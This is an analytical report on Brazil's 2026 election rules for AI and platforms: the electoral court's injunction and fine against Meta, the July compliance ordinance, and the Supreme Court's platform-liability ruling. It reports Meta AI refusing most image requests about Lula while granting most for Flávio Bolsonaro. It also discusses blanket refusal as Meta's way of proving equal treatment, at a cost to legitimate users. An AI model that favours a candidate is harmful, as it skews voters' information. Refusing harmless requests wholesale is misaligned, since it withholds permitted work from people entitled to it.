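Since March, Article 9-J has allowed electoral courts to bring specialists in digital forensics and AI into election cases through agreements with the universities and other bodies that employ them. Candidates and parties can still hire their own experts. Boselli and colleagues expect such agreements to make decisions faster and better reasoned. In June, Nunes Marques listed wider cooperation with universities and forensic experts among the court's precautions, according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). But Article 9-J sets no deadline for an expert's answer and adds no step to the summary procedure, so its value depends on whether a judge can reach an expert the same day.

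In August the court created an advisory council on disinformation and AI. Specialists from ten fields will advise the court's presidency on the integrity, transparency and legitimacy of the election (TSE, 2026). The council can help the president prepare for new kinds of fakes, but that is different from examining a particular clip for an auxiliary judge at short notice.

The court also signed a good-practice agreement on AI with the Attorney General's Office (AGU) on 3 August, according to the TSE (2026). The AGU represents the federal government, whose head, Lula, was a candidate. In October it asked Veja for a right of reply over the Vorcaro audio, Bahia Notícias reported. The AGU may have useful technical staff, but a judge could not treat it as a neutral expert in a dispute about Lula. The Federal Police have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they answer to the Ministry of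 Justice.

AI companies may know more about their own products than any outside examiner. In March, Neisser doubted that the court would reach an agreement with OpenAI in time, but by September the court's cooperation network included OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, according to Correio Braziliense. The TSE and ElevenLabs agreed on a list of "forbidden voices", which may prevent some fakes made with the company's software but doesn't prevent clones made with other tools, including the ten systems that Gris and colleagues used.

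The person whose voice is in dispute is one easy source of evidence. Candidates usually know whether they said something, so a judge could require a signed denial before ordering removal, and fine a candidate whose denial later proves false. This would discourage casual claims that a real recording is fake. It would help less with a recording like Vorcaro's, in which the candidate is not the speaker.

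## Orders about algorithms and chatbots

In October 2026 the electoral court went beyond individual posts and ordered Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to treat the two candidates in the presidential run-off in a particular way in its systems. Judges can watch a disputed video, but they have more difficulty finding out whether a recommendation system favours one candidate, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

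### The coalition's complaint

Lula's coalition accused Meta of selectively limiting the reach of posts by the campaign and its supporters. By 10 October, fifteen days before the run-off, the court had given Meta 48 hours to answer, according to Meio News' *TSE dá 48h para Meta provar tratamento igual a Lula e Flávio* (2026). The coalition also complained about restrictions on its advertising account, a network of profiles it considered inauthentic, unlabelled AI content, and election advertisements from buyers who had no right to place them.

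Meta AI, an assistant built into all three apps, came into the case a few days later. On 13 October the campaign tested it by asking for pictures. It refused to make images supporting Lula but produced campaign material for Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Sputnik Brasil's *TSE proíbe Meta de restringir conteúdos de Lula e Flávio* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its account largely matches the court's. Meta said the cause was an isolated fault that it had already fixed, and that it was temporarily blocking images of candidates to comply with the election rules.

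Meta's statement in *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos* (Richter, 2026) suggests a possible cause. The company said it had taken further steps to also block images from prompts containing only a candidate's first name and ballot number. A filter that recognises "Lula" could easily miss "Flávio", a common first name in Brazil. This explanation is only an inference from Meta's wording, but it would make the fault an ordinary engineering mistake that happened to help one side.

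At the November judgment, the coalition's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, doubted that so many errors were accidental. He said Meta called everything an error without explaining why the errors hurt only one side, according to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026). But Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign had also told the court that Meta was harming the campaign's content, as Oliveira's *Ministro do TSE dá 24 horas para a Meta comprovar isonomia* (2026) reported. Meta's lawyers called the accusations of favouritism "false and unfounded", and the company argued that the outside surveys behind them ignored repeated views of the same video and differences between the campaigns' digital strategies.

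### Seventeen commands

On 15 October Marco Aurélio Bellizze, the rapporteur, granted part of the coalition's request. He found no proof of deliberate manipulation and too little evidence to call the chatbot's fault intentional or recurrent. His injunction still contained 17 orders, in force until the end of the run-off, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day of non-compliance. Meta had 24 hours to correct its systems. By the next evening Azevedo Marques, Mendonça and Aranha had voted with Bellizze in an online session, forming a majority of four out of seven, and the full court later confirmed the injunction.

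Meta got a better procedure than most people whose posts were removed. It had a chance to respond before the injunction, and other judges reviewed it almost immediately.

The court's summary of Bellizze's final vote, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), describes most of the orders. The broadest barred Meta from reducing the distribution of political content about either candidate, dropping it from recommendations or restricting it in searches. According to Sputnik Brasil, the exceptions were election rules, court orders, and existing company policies that Meta applied equally to both sides. Meta was already keeping the candidates' official profiles out of its recommendations, and the court ordered it to stop extending that exclusion to supporters' profiles.

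The advertising orders were more concrete. Meta had to lift the restrictions it had wrongly placed on the Lula campaign's advertising account and deliver the promotion the campaign had bought but not received. If an automated system restricted either candidate's account, a person had to review the decision within two hours and Meta had to tell the court. The company also had to block election advertisements from unauthorised buyers and switch off paid promotion by the legal deadline before the vote.

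Meta had to check whether 1,204 posts complied with the AI labelling rules, repair its labelling tool, and keep new synthetic content offline during the blackout around election day. It also had to finish investigating 255 suspected inauthentic profiles and disable an account that replaced one a court had already blocked.

Meta AI had to apply the same criterion to both candidates, granting or refusing equivalent requests alike. Meta also had to treat reports sent through its dedicated complaint channels equally. Most of the remaining commands seem to have required the company to tell the court what it had done.

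The court based all these commands on Article 9-D, which sets out the platforms' duty of care. The article is a weak basis for the commands on reach, since it mainly concerns false claims about elections and does not mention equal distribution. The chatbot command has a firmer basis in Article 28, § 1-C, which TSE training material summarises as forbidding AI systems any form of political favour or disfavour.

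### A report in Pacific time

Meta filed a report, but Bellizze found it of little use. It listed many moderation measures, with English terms and Pacific times, but did not separate those that followed court orders from those the company had chosen itself. According to Macia (2026), in *Ministro do TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade entre candidatos*, he therefore could not check a claim that about 70% of the list came from court orders.

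On the night of Sunday 18 October, Bellizze gave Meta another 24 hours to prove, in Portuguese, that it had complied with 11 items of the injunction. If it failed, the daily fine would double to R$1 million. Meta had also been following its own timetable. Bellizze wrote that unilaterally replacing the court's deadlines "amounts to non-compliance", especially in a case whose usefulness depended on timing. Oliveira reported that filing an appeal did not excuse the company either.

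Two days later, Meta denied disobeying the orders and described changes to its platforms (Macia, 2026, *Meta presta informações ao TSE e nega descumprimento de decisão*). The same day, the court heard the company and both campaigns at a meeting Meta had requested (Kusumoto, 2026, *TSE ouve Meta e campanhas de Flávio e Lula sobre distribuição*). Nunes Marques had also met Meta's representatives on the day of the injunction to discuss the complaints about the chatbot.

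Flávio Bolsonaro had less influence on the case than his rival. Bellizze let him join as an interested third party, but rejected requests that would have widened the dispute. When he challenged these limits, the court replied that a third party must accept a case as it stands. This is ordinary procedure, and he could have filed his own complaint. But as a result, the coalition's list of grievances largely determined what "equal treatment" covered. The orders to repair an advertising account and make up for missing promotion benefited only Lula's campaign.

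### What the court found on 10 November

The full court ruled unanimously on 10 November, sixteen days after the run-off. Bellizze held that the case continued after the election because the court still had to decide whether Meta had obeyed and, if not, what the consequences would be. The table gives the main findings.

| Subject | Done | Done late | Done in part or not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
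| Reach and recommendation | Limiting the exclusion from recommendations to official profiles | | Not restricting political content; technical data on reach |
| Advertising | Restoring the Lula campaign's account; delivering the promotion it was owed | Stopping advertisements from unauthorised buyers | Human review and notice of automated restrictions; switching off paid promotion; an itemised report on suspended advertisements |
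| AI labels | Checking the 1,204 posts | | Repairing the labelling tool |
| Suspected inauthentic profiles | | Investigating the 255 profiles | |
| Meta AI | | | Applying the same criterion to both candidates; information on its filters |

About a fifth of the entries in the report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. Meta offered what the court called generic declarations of equal treatment to show that it had not restricted political content. It also never supplied an account of the specific steps it had taken, which was due within 48 hours. A consolidated report arrived after the run-off, but the court refused to accept it as a substitute.

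According to Meta's own data, reported by Macia (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Flávio Bolsonaro and 98.1% of requests concerning Lula before the company corrected the chatbot. It therefore granted about 75% of the Bolsonaro requests and 2% of the Lula requests, a ratio of roughly forty to one. Bellizze accepted that Meta had since narrowed the gap, but found no proof that the chatbot now treated the two identically.

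These figures are slightly awkward for the court as well as for Meta, because the court's own rules forbid AI systems to favour a candidate, and a poster for either man arguably does that. On this reading, the chatbot was nearly right to refuse Lula's supporters and wrong to help Flávio Bolsonaro's. The coalition could show unequal treatment without having any right to the images its supporters were refused.

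### How the fine adds up

The court fined Meta R$7.5 million for nine days of non-compliance, which matches three days at R$500,000 and six at R$1 million. If the days are counted back from the run-off, the lower rate presumably applied from 17 to 19 October and the higher one from 20 to 25 October, after the second deadline had passed.

Bellizze justified the amount by Meta's delay, its incomplete compliance and the poor quality of its information, some of which was in a foreign language or too aggregated to check. He set one fine for Meta's conduct as a whole, so the court did not have to set an amount for each of seventeen failures. But this makes the fine hard for an outsider to assess, and it may give a company that has already missed one command little financial reason to comply quickly with the others.

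The court did not find that Meta had intended to favour a candidate. Bellizze wrote that such a finding would need robust evidence, which a fast and limited procedure could not provide. For the same reason, he rejected the coalition's request to sanction Meta for an affront to the dignity of the courts. He also refused to raise the fine to R$10 million. The fine goes to the public fund that finances political parties, not to Lula's party (Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026)).

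The Agência Brasil report carried by JC said that the court would keep investigating whether Meta had favoured anyone. However, the vote decided this complaint, upholding it in part. A finding on intent would need a different kind of lawsuit, with time for expert evidence. The court found that Meta obeyed late and incompletely, but did not decide whether its systems were biased.

### The July order on explaining moderation

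The court already had another way to obtain information from platforms. On 27 July Nunes Marques signed Portaria 463 (TSE (2026)), an ordinance setting the terms of the compliance plans that Article 125-B requires. It covers social networks, messaging services with public channels, and services that let users generate synthetic content, if they have more than five million monthly users in Brazil. Companies had to file their plans by 16 August, the day the official campaign began, and must report on the results by 19 December.

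In its plan, a platform must name the main signals it uses to rank, recommend or limit political content, and announce relevant changes for the election period. It must also describe how it detects coordinated fake accounts and distinguishes them from legitimate organising. An AI company's plan must describe the safeguards that stop its chatbot from recommending candidates, and how the company tests whether users can get round them. Companies may choose their technical methods, but a company's statement alone does not prove that it has complied.

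Each plan has a public layer and a restricted one. The public layer must include a plain description of each measure and an overall indicator of its results. Technical parameters, test methods and detailed data may go into the restricted layer if publishing them would reveal trade secrets or help people evade the measures. For chatbots, the ordinance requires companies to keep the specific results of their safeguard tests restricted. This is sensible for a list of prompts that defeat a filter, since publishing it would lead to more fakes. It is harder to justify for a refusal rate by candidate, which voters could use without any benefit to forgers.

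A company may even withhold information from the court. It can cite trade secrets, a foreign law, or that the information is technically impossible to express in words or documents. The last ground could matter a good deal for AI systems, whose makers often cannot explain in words why a model gave a particular answer. Nunes Marques, as president, decides whether to accept a refusal. If he rejects it, the ordinance provides for a public note of partial non-compliance. The court can also order an audit, and campaigns or prosecutors can file a complaint about any breach.

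The ordinance fills the two gaps that Boselli and colleagues found in Article 125-B by requiring plans to have a public layer and by covering companies that sell no political promotion. But if Boselli and colleagues are right that the article exempted those companies, Nunes Marques acted alone in extending a duty that the full court had approved in narrower terms. The penalty is also weakest for the companies he added. A platform that files no plan cannot obtain the registrations linked to political advertising, which has little effect on a chatbot company that sells no political advertisements.

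The plans could not have replaced Bellizze's injunction, because under the ordinance a company has at least ten working days to answer a request for clarification. The answer to a request sent on 15 October would have been due after the run-off.

### What judges can check without experts

Bellizze acknowledged that a complaint under Article 96 does not allow for expert examination. He checked compliance using the documents in the file, including secret ones, without a technical investigation.

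That was enough for much of the case. A judge can see without an engineer's help that a report is in English, that a fifth of its entries have gaps, or that it arrived after the vote. It is also easy to establish whether a campaign can use its advertising account again, especially when the campaign is a party to the case and would object if it could not. The findings of delay and poor disclosure, which are the basis for the fine, are therefore fairly solid.

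Chatbots are also easier to supervise than they may seem. Anyone can send the same request hundreds of times, changing only the candidate's name, and count the refusals. A court could run this paired test in an afternoon, without seeing any of the company's code. Independent researchers were already testing chatbots from outside. *Boca de IA* (2026), a research series from the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), asked AI systems whom to vote for in March 2026, before the new rules took effect, and again in May.

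A paired test would also be better evidence than Meta's refusal rates, which apparently count whatever users asked for. If one candidate's supporters had asked for more nude images or obvious fakes, the rates would differ even if the filter treated the candidates equally. Such a difference in requests probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 24.7% and 98.1%, particularly as Meta admitted a fault. If the gap were five points, a judge could not tell whether the filter or the requests had caused it.

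The lack of experts matters most when a court has to judge how widely a platform spreads posts. Outsiders can count a post's views, but they cannot see how the system would have treated the same post from the other campaign. A judge can demand a list of every restriction on political accounts, with dates and reasons. The judge can then check whether the same reasons led to the same results on both sides, but still has to trust that the list is complete.

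Secrecy made this worse, because the coalition's lawyers could read most of the documents Meta filed, some only at the court's registry and without making copies, but not the technical ones about its algorithms. Meta has good reason to keep those from advertisers, competitors and spammers. But if the opposing side cannot see them and the judges have no expert to explain them, perhaps nobody outside Meta has both read and understood them. An independent specialist, bound to secrecy, could read such documents for both sides, but the summary procedure does not provide for one.

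In effect, the injunction also required Meta to prove its own neutrality. Meta had the data, which is a good reason to put the burden on it. But no company can fully prove that a system never disadvantages anyone, so a court that wanted to fine a platform could always find the proof incomplete. Bellizze mostly avoided this problem by citing specific documents that Meta could have supplied but did not. His finding that Meta AI had not been shown to treat the candidates identically comes closer to the problem, because the court never said what evidence would have been enough.

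### Equal by which measure

Abrão (2026) reported in *TSE exige tratamento igualitário a Lula e Flávio nas redes da Meta* that Bellizze had told Meta to adopt criteria that would guarantee neutrality. Whether a recommender system is neutral depends heavily on how neutrality is measured.

Suppose candidate A has 12 million followers and candidate B has 8 million. A's typical video gets 3 million views and B's gets 2 million, but A makes short clips that people watch twice on average, while B's viewers watch once. A leads on views, B leads on people reached (2 million to 1.5 million), and both get one view for every four followers. Each campaign could use accurate figures to argue in court that the platform favored the other. Meta's point about repeated views and different strategies is therefore a serious one, although it doesn't establish that Meta's systems were fair.

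Equal reach for all candidates would be a poor goal. People follow, watch and share some candidates more than others, so a platform could equalise reach only by hiding popular posts or promoting unpopular ones.

A better definition is that a post would travel just as far if it supported the other candidate and everything else, including the audience's response, stayed the same. This allows unequal results but forbids treating a post differently because of whom it supports. Bellizze's command on reach is close to this, since it let Meta keep restrictions under existing policies that Meta applied to both sides.

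Even identical rules can have unequal effects. Meta told the court that, for technical reasons, it could not recommend posts that an official profile publishes jointly with another account. The court accepted this because the limit applied to both candidates. But a campaign that relied on joint posts with singers and influencers would lose much more reach than one that did not. Judges could reasonably tolerate such a difference when it is an unintended result of the platform's design. They would have more reason to worry if a platform introduced the limit in October, knowing which campaign used joint posts. The ordinance's duty to announce ranking changes in advance is useful for this reason.

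The ordinance requires platforms to explain how they measure the reach of political content against that of general content. However, it does not require the comparison that this case needed, between one candidate's reach and another's.

### Compared with removing a post

The court described its commands as adjustments to tools that did not interfere with anyone's speech, which is a fair description of the main ones. An order not to bury political posts adds to what voters can see, and a two-hour human review protects a campaign from an automated error in the last week before the vote. If Bellizze had wrongly told Meta to restore a supporter's posts to its recommendations, some users would have seen posts that they could scroll past. That would have done less harm than wrongly removing a genuine video, which stops everyone from seeing it.

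Some of the 17 commands restricted speech directly. Meta had to disable an account, stop certain advertisements and enforce the blackout on new synthetic content. These were effectively takedowns, and the profile owners and advertisers were not parties to the case. The coalition supplied the list of 255 profiles, some of which may have belonged to real people who simply disliked Lula. Bellizze took the more careful course of ordering Meta to finish investigating the profiles instead of deleting them all.

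Orders about algorithms also affect far more people than a takedown does, and their effects are harder to notice. Someone whose post is removed will eventually notice, but a shopkeeper whose political posts reach half as many people after a ranking change will probably never know, and so cannot complain.

An order to treat both sides alike can also leave everyone with less political content. Bellizze allowed Meta AI either to grant equivalent requests or to refuse them, and Meta chose to refuse. Flávio Bolsonaro's supporters lost their images without Lula's supporters gaining any, and any teacher who wanted a harmless, labelled cartoon of the two candidates for a civics lesson could no longer get one. Refusing was rational for Meta because it is the easiest way to prove equal treatment. For the same reason, a platform that faces a penalty of R$1 million a day unless it can prove equal treatment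 might decide to show less politics in its feeds.

The ordinance's comparison between political and general content might reveal whether a platform had achieved neutrality by hiding politics from everyone. Whether it does will depend on how much of the data companies put in the public part of their December reports.

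## The Supreme Court's change to platform liability

The orders to Meta rested on rules for election campaigns. For most other posts, a platform's liability depends on Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the internet law that Congress passed in 2014. In June 2025 the Supreme Court (STF) replaced much of that article with its own rules. A platform can now owe damages for ignoring a private complaint about a post, even if no judge has reviewed the post.

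### Article 19 and the two lawsuits

The free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (2025) is named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not Article 19 of the Marco Civil. It compares civil liability to that of a driver who negligently causes an accident and has to compensate the victim. Someone who posts a defamatory video is plainly in that position. It is harder to decide when the company that hosts and spreads the video should also pay.

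Under a law Brazil's Congress passed in 2014, a platform was liable for damages only if it disobeyed a court order to remove specific content. The stated purpose, quoted by Itabira Online, was to secure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. Platforms could still delete posts under their own terms. *From Shield to Scrutiny* (2025), by Massaro and Reis of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, describes two exceptions. Article 21 of the law required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent once they received a notice, and the courts applied a similar rule to copyright.

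The Supreme Court changed the article in two appeals, Themes 533 and 987, neither of which involved AI. The court's own summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, describes both cases. In one, someone created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a woman who had no account and used it to insult people. She reported the profile through Facebook's own tool, but Facebook left it up. A small-claims court made the company delete it but refused her damages, which an appeal court then awarded. In the other case, users of the social network Orkut set up a group that called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut refused to remove the group. A court then ordered it to do so and to pay the teacher. Both companies argued that they owed nothing because they had obeyed the judge.

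### The ruling of 26 June 2025

The court held by 8 votes to 3 that Article 19 was partially unconstitutional, with Mendonça, Fachin and Nunes Marques dissenting. According to the law firm Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime*, seven justices had agreed on unconstitutionality by 12 June but disagreed about its scope. They settled their differences in a thesis of 14 items, which all Brazilian courts must follow until Congress passes a new law.

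The thesis creates four regimes. The table uses the wording that the court settled on in June 2026.

| Content | When the platform is liable | What excuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes and civil wrongs against honour; private email, private messages and closed meetings | It disobeys a specific court order | Obeying the order |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | It receives a private notice and leaves the content up | Reasonable doubt about unlawfulness, after a diligent review |
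| Unlawful content in paid advertisements or boosted posts, or spread by artificial means | From the start, because the court presumes fault | Proof that it acted diligently and removed the content within a reasonable time |
| Grave crimes on a closed list | It fails systemically to prevent or remove such content | Adequate preventive and removal measures |

The court kept the old rule for offences against honour (defamation, slander and insult) to protect criticism, even uncomfortable criticism. The Orkut teacher would therefore still need a court order today. Mendonça's vote prevailed on the outcome of her case, although he had lost on the general question.

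Congress had set a notice rule for intimate images in Article 21, and the court extended it to most other unlawful content. The court presumes that platforms know of unlawful content in advertisements because they approve advertisements before running them.

The closed list of grave crimes covers attacks on democracy, terrorism, incitement to suicide or self-harm, discrimination, crimes against women because of their sex, sexual and other grave crimes against children and vulnerable people, and human trafficking. For these, a platform has a duty of care and must act without waiting for a notice. It is liable under this regime only for systemic failure, which means failing to adopt adequate measures. To be adequate, the measures must offer the highest level of safety that current technology allows for that type of service. A single post that the platform misses is not a systemic failure, and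 the notice rule applies to it instead.

No category covers AI-generated content as such, so the treatment of a deepfake depends on what its maker does with it. The thesis also concerns only content "generated by third parties", so it leaves open who is liable if a company's own chatbot defames someone, because the company arguably produced that content.

### Copies, bots and elections

Once a court has recognised a post as offensive, every social network must remove identical content after a notice, even one from a private person, without a new court order. This is narrower than the electoral court's rule, which covers "substantially equivalent" posts. But the thesis does not require the judicial decision to be final, so one judge's provisional injunction might be enough to remove copies from every network. Massaro and Reis are concerned that the rule has no clear exception for journalism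 or humour.

The 2025 text also presumed platforms liable for unlawful content spread through an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)". The mention of chatbots was odd because a chatbot usually answers one person at a time and doesn't distribute content. In 2026 the court replaced the phrase with "artificial mechanisms for the inorganic dissemination of unlawful content". Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the new wording avoids suggesting that automation is unlawful in itself.

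The thesis exempts electoral legislation and the electoral court's regulations, so that court's stricter liability rules still apply in campaigns. The rules for a fake can therefore depend on whether its victim is a candidate. Nunes Marques voted against the new regime in 2025, but in March 2026 he drafted electoral rules that made platforms liable in more cases without a court order. The two positions are compatible if he regards elections as a special case, which is also the premise of the exemption.

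### The clarification of 17 June 2026

Parties filed thirteen motions asking the court to clarify the ruling. Coutinho (2026), in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*, reported that Fachin, by then the court's president, announced a revised thesis on 17 June 2026, and that the court adopted it unanimously and made it final at once. Although the adoption was unanimous, the text in Toffoli's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli* records that some justices were outvoted on particular points. For example, Mendonça and Nunes Marques opposed making platforms jointly liable with the author, and Dino opposed the defence of reasonable doubt.

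Under Article 21, the platform was only secondarily liable, behind the person who posted the content. Joint liability matters to victims because they can now claim the full amount from the platform, which is usually easier to find and better able to pay than an anonymous user. In return, the platform gained the defence of reasonable doubt. The court also changed the "presumption of liability" for advertisements to a rebuttable presumption of fault, confirming that a platform that behaved properly owes nothing.

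The ruling applies from 5 August 2025, when the court published the minutes of its first judgment. It also covers older posts that stayed online after that date, but it does not reopen cases that had already ended. Platforms had 60 days from 18 June 2026 to put in place the structural measures for the duty of care, which gave them until about 17 August, the day after the official election campaign began.

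Read literally, the first date makes a platform that rejected a notice in September 2025 jointly liable under wording the court wrote nine months later. The platform's lawyers could not have known at the time about joint liability or the records they would need to prove reasonable doubt.

The court also left out some practical rules that its members had discussed. As Trench Rossi Watanabe points out, the thesis sets neither detailed requirements for a valid notice nor deadlines for removing content. It also does not limit the duty of care to manifestly unlawful content, although Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Fux wanted such wording.

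### A fake confession and a fake cure

Suppose someone uses AI to make a fake video of a clinic owner in Belo Horizonte admitting to diluting vaccines, and posts it on Instagram when no election is under way. Under the old rule, she could report the video, but Instagram would owe her damages only if she sued, identified the post and won a court order to remove it, and Instagram then disobeyed. If copies appeared on TikTok, TikTok could also leave them up until a court ordered it to remove them.

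If judges treat the video as an attack on her honour, the new rules do not change the first step. Instagram may remove the video when she complains, but it does not have to pay damages if it waits for a court order. The new rules help her more after a court has ruled, because she can use that one decision to have identical copies removed from TikTok, X and any other social network. If the video came from a fake account, she could also report the account and rely on the notice rule.

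The clinic owner's lawyer might not need a court order. A fake that copies her face and voice uses her image without permission, and the Constitution protects image separately from honour. *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability* (2025), by Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, summarises the leading vote by Luiz Fux, which made a private notice enough for violations of honour, image or privacy. The final thesis excluded only honour from the notice rule, so a notice about her image could arguably oblige Instagram to act.

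If judges accept that argument, removing a written accusation against her would require a court order, but removing the same accusation in a deepfake would not. The distinction is defensible, since a deepfake fabricates evidence as well as making a claim. But a politician could use the same argument outside a campaign to have a satirical clone removed without a court order.

The new rules change much more for a fraudulent advertisement. Suppose a scammer clones a well-known doctor's face and voice to sell a fake diabetes cure, and pays Facebook to show the clip to people over 60. A retired bus driver loses R$3,000. Under the wording of Article 19, Facebook owed him nothing unless it had disobeyed a court order about that advertisement, and he could hardly have obtained one before he knew it was a fraud. Under the thesis, the court presumes that Facebook was at fault from the day the advertisement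 ran, unless Facebook proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time.

If the scammer posts the same clip without paying, the presumption applies only if bots or similar means spread it. Otherwise Facebook has to act once someone reports it.

Barata objects that approving an advertisement does not equip a company to judge difficult legal questions about it. This is a fair objection for paid posts about abortion or policing, where lawful and unlawful speech can be hard to tell apart, but a weak one for a clip of a doctor promoting a miracle cure. The platform takes money for the clip and can ask the advertiser for proof of identity and of the doctor's consent.

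The thesis does not settle which rule prevails if someone pays to promote the clinic video. The video would then be both an attack on honour, for which liability requires a court order, and a paid post, for which the court presumes the platform is at fault.

### Why a platform might delete too much

According to Itabira Online's summary, Mendonça argued in his dissent that platforms are not responsible for their users' exercise of free expression. Critics outside the court say that private notices, like the electoral court's liability rules, give platforms more reason to delete posts than to keep them.

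Suppose an ordinary post earns a platform R$5 and losing a lawsuit over it would cost R$10,000. If the platform considers only money, it should delete the post as soon as the chance of losing exceeds one in 2,000. The defence of reasonable doubt makes losing less likely, but the platform has to review the notice carefully and keep records to prove that it did. If the review costs R$20, deleting the post is cheaper even if the platform is certain it would win. Real platforms also want to keep their users, so they will not delete everything, but they will probably defend popular accounts more readily than those with few followers.

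The breadth of the term "unlawful acts" makes this worse. Massaro and Reis worry about posts on drug policy and reproductive rights, and point out that Brazil has thousands of judges who can reach different conclusions. A cautious company will tend to plan for the strictest judges. Massaro and Reis find the duty of care just as uncertain, since one judge could treat ten posts as a systemic failure while another required hundreds.

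For content on the grave list, an author who sues to restore a post has to show that it was lawful, as under the electoral rules. The platform owes no compensation even if the author wins. Since 2026 the author or the platform can also ask a judge for a provisional order to stop the removal, although the author will seldom learn of the removal in time.

The old rule had the opposite fault. Leaving the fake profile up cost Facebook nothing, so it had no financial reason to read the complaint carefully. Any liability rule makes victims or speakers bear some of the harm from mistakes, and Article 19 put most of it on victims. The new rule moves much of it to speakers, who often have less reason to sue over a removed post than a victim has to sue over a fake.

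Keeping honour cases with judges limits the damage considerably. Massaro and Reis call this a significant achievement because powerful people often use honour claims to intimidate journalists. They cite monitoring data in which most lawsuits identified as judicial harassment of journalists rely on honour. They also regard the ruling as a middle ground, since Toffoli had first proposed striking down all of Article 19 and imposing strict liability (liability without fault) for a wide range of content. The protection will be weaker if claimants can avoid it by complaining about their image instead.

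The thesis requires platforms to publish annual reports on the private notices they receive. The reports could show how often platforms delete posts after a complaint, but not how many of the deleted posts were lawful. Outside researchers would need a sample of the deleted posts to find that out.

### Fourteen items from two cases

The other main criticism is that the court wrote a regulatory code. In deciding two disputes about insults, it made rules on terrorism, online marketplaces, transparency reports and the powers of a foreign company's representative in Brazil. The court presented its rules as an interpretation of Article 19, but Congress had written that platforms could be liable only if they disobeyed a court order, and no ordinary reading of that text makes them liable for ignoring a private notice.

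CNJ (2025), a booklet on press freedom from the National Council of Justice, which supervises the judiciary, defends the ruling. It argues that the Supreme Court did not legislate but decided concrete cases and set criteria that will last until Congress acts. It adds that the court could not refuse to judge just because a law was out of date or the subject was divisive. According to Barata, Fux called his approach "minimalist" in his vote and invited a dialogue with Congress.

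The court had to decide the two appeals and give lower courts a rule to follow. If it had only declared Article 19 partly invalid, thousands of judges would have invented their own replacements. That need justifies the notice rule fairly well, because the court took it from a model that Congress had already adopted in Article 21. It is a much weaker justification for the closed list of grave crimes and the company's duty to maintain an office in Brazil. Neither appeal required these additions, so it is strange to describe the ruling as "minimalist".

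Barata also objects that a duty to run good systems needs an independent regulator that can inspect them over time, as in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and that the court did not provide for one. Without a regulator, ordinary judges would have had to assess the design of a company's moderation system in lawsuits over particular harms.

### The argument from an inactive Congress

Besides citing Congress's failure to act, the majority held that Article 19 gave too little protection to fundamental rights and to democracy. As Barata explains, the justices relied on a doctrine that requires the state to protect people's rights against private harm as well as respect those rights itself. They also thought that lawsuits were too slow to prevent irreparable harm and that platforms moderated content mainly to please advertisers. Moraes argued that self-regulation had failed and that platforms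 only pretended to be neutral, as Correio Braziliense's *Moraes* (2025) reported.

If that is right, the court had to act whether or not Congress was working on a bill, because a court should not apply a law that violates the Constitution. The argument is strongest for fraud and fake profiles, where delay badly hurts the victim and removal poses little risk to free speech. It is weaker as a criticism of Article 19 as a whole, since victims could go to court, and both claimants got the content removed that way. That remedy was slow and costly, but this might have justified faster court procedures as easily as private notices.

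Congress's inaction is a weaker argument for court-made rules on platform liability than for rules on campaign deepfakes, because Congress had already legislated on platform liability. Article 19 was still in force when Congress later failed to agree on a new platform law, so that failure can also be read as a decision to keep Article 19.

The court has promised that its rules are temporary, and Congress may replace them. But Congress probably cannot simply restore Article 19, because the court has held that the article's general rule protects rights too little. The court's appeal to Congress appears sincere, but the ruling made it easier for Congress to do nothing, and anyone who prefers the court's rules to a likely bill now has a reason to block the bill.

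### What the president and Congress did next

On 20 May 2026, four weeks before the court finished clarifying its thesis, Lula signed two decrees on platforms. The main one, *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026), repeats the court's categories and adds some of the procedure that the court left out. A notice is void unless it identifies the post, the possible offence and the sender. When a platform removes a post after a notice, it must tell the author the specific reason and how to contest the removal. Platforms must also consider context, including satire and parody, and act against people who abuse the notice system.

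The decree is also usefully narrower than the thesis. Apart from misleading advertising, it requires platforms to remove only criminal content after a notice, not everything that might be a civil wrong. So if Instagram rejects the clinic owner's notice about her image, it may risk a lawsuit but probably not an administrative penalty for that refusal.

The decree requires platforms to keep information about each advertisement and its buyer for a year after the advertisement stops running. That would help the bus driver find out who paid for the one with the fake doctor.

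The decree makes the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) the regulator. The agency may assess whether a platform handles notices properly, but it may not ask a platform to remove individual posts or penalise it solely over one decision. These limits address part of Barata's criticism and are an important safeguard when the president who signs the decree is about to run for re-election. In June the court added a sentence to its thesis recognising the executive's power to regulate the subject. Trench Rossi Watanabe read the addition as a possible acknowledgement of the decrees.

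The legal basis is still doubtful. A president may issue decrees to carry out laws, but this one carries out a court's thesis that contradicts the text of the law. Senator Esperidião Amin argued in August that it invaded Congress's exclusive powers and would push platforms to remove posts preventively (Senado Federal, *Para Amin, decreto sobre plataformas na internet estimula censura prévia*, 2026). ABLE, an association, had already asked for the decrees to be suspended, arguing that the government had done no impact analysis and that the rules could favour the largest companies and drive out small ones (Machado da Costa, *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*, 2026). The regulator could address the second complaint by setting lighter duties for small platforms, which the decree allows.

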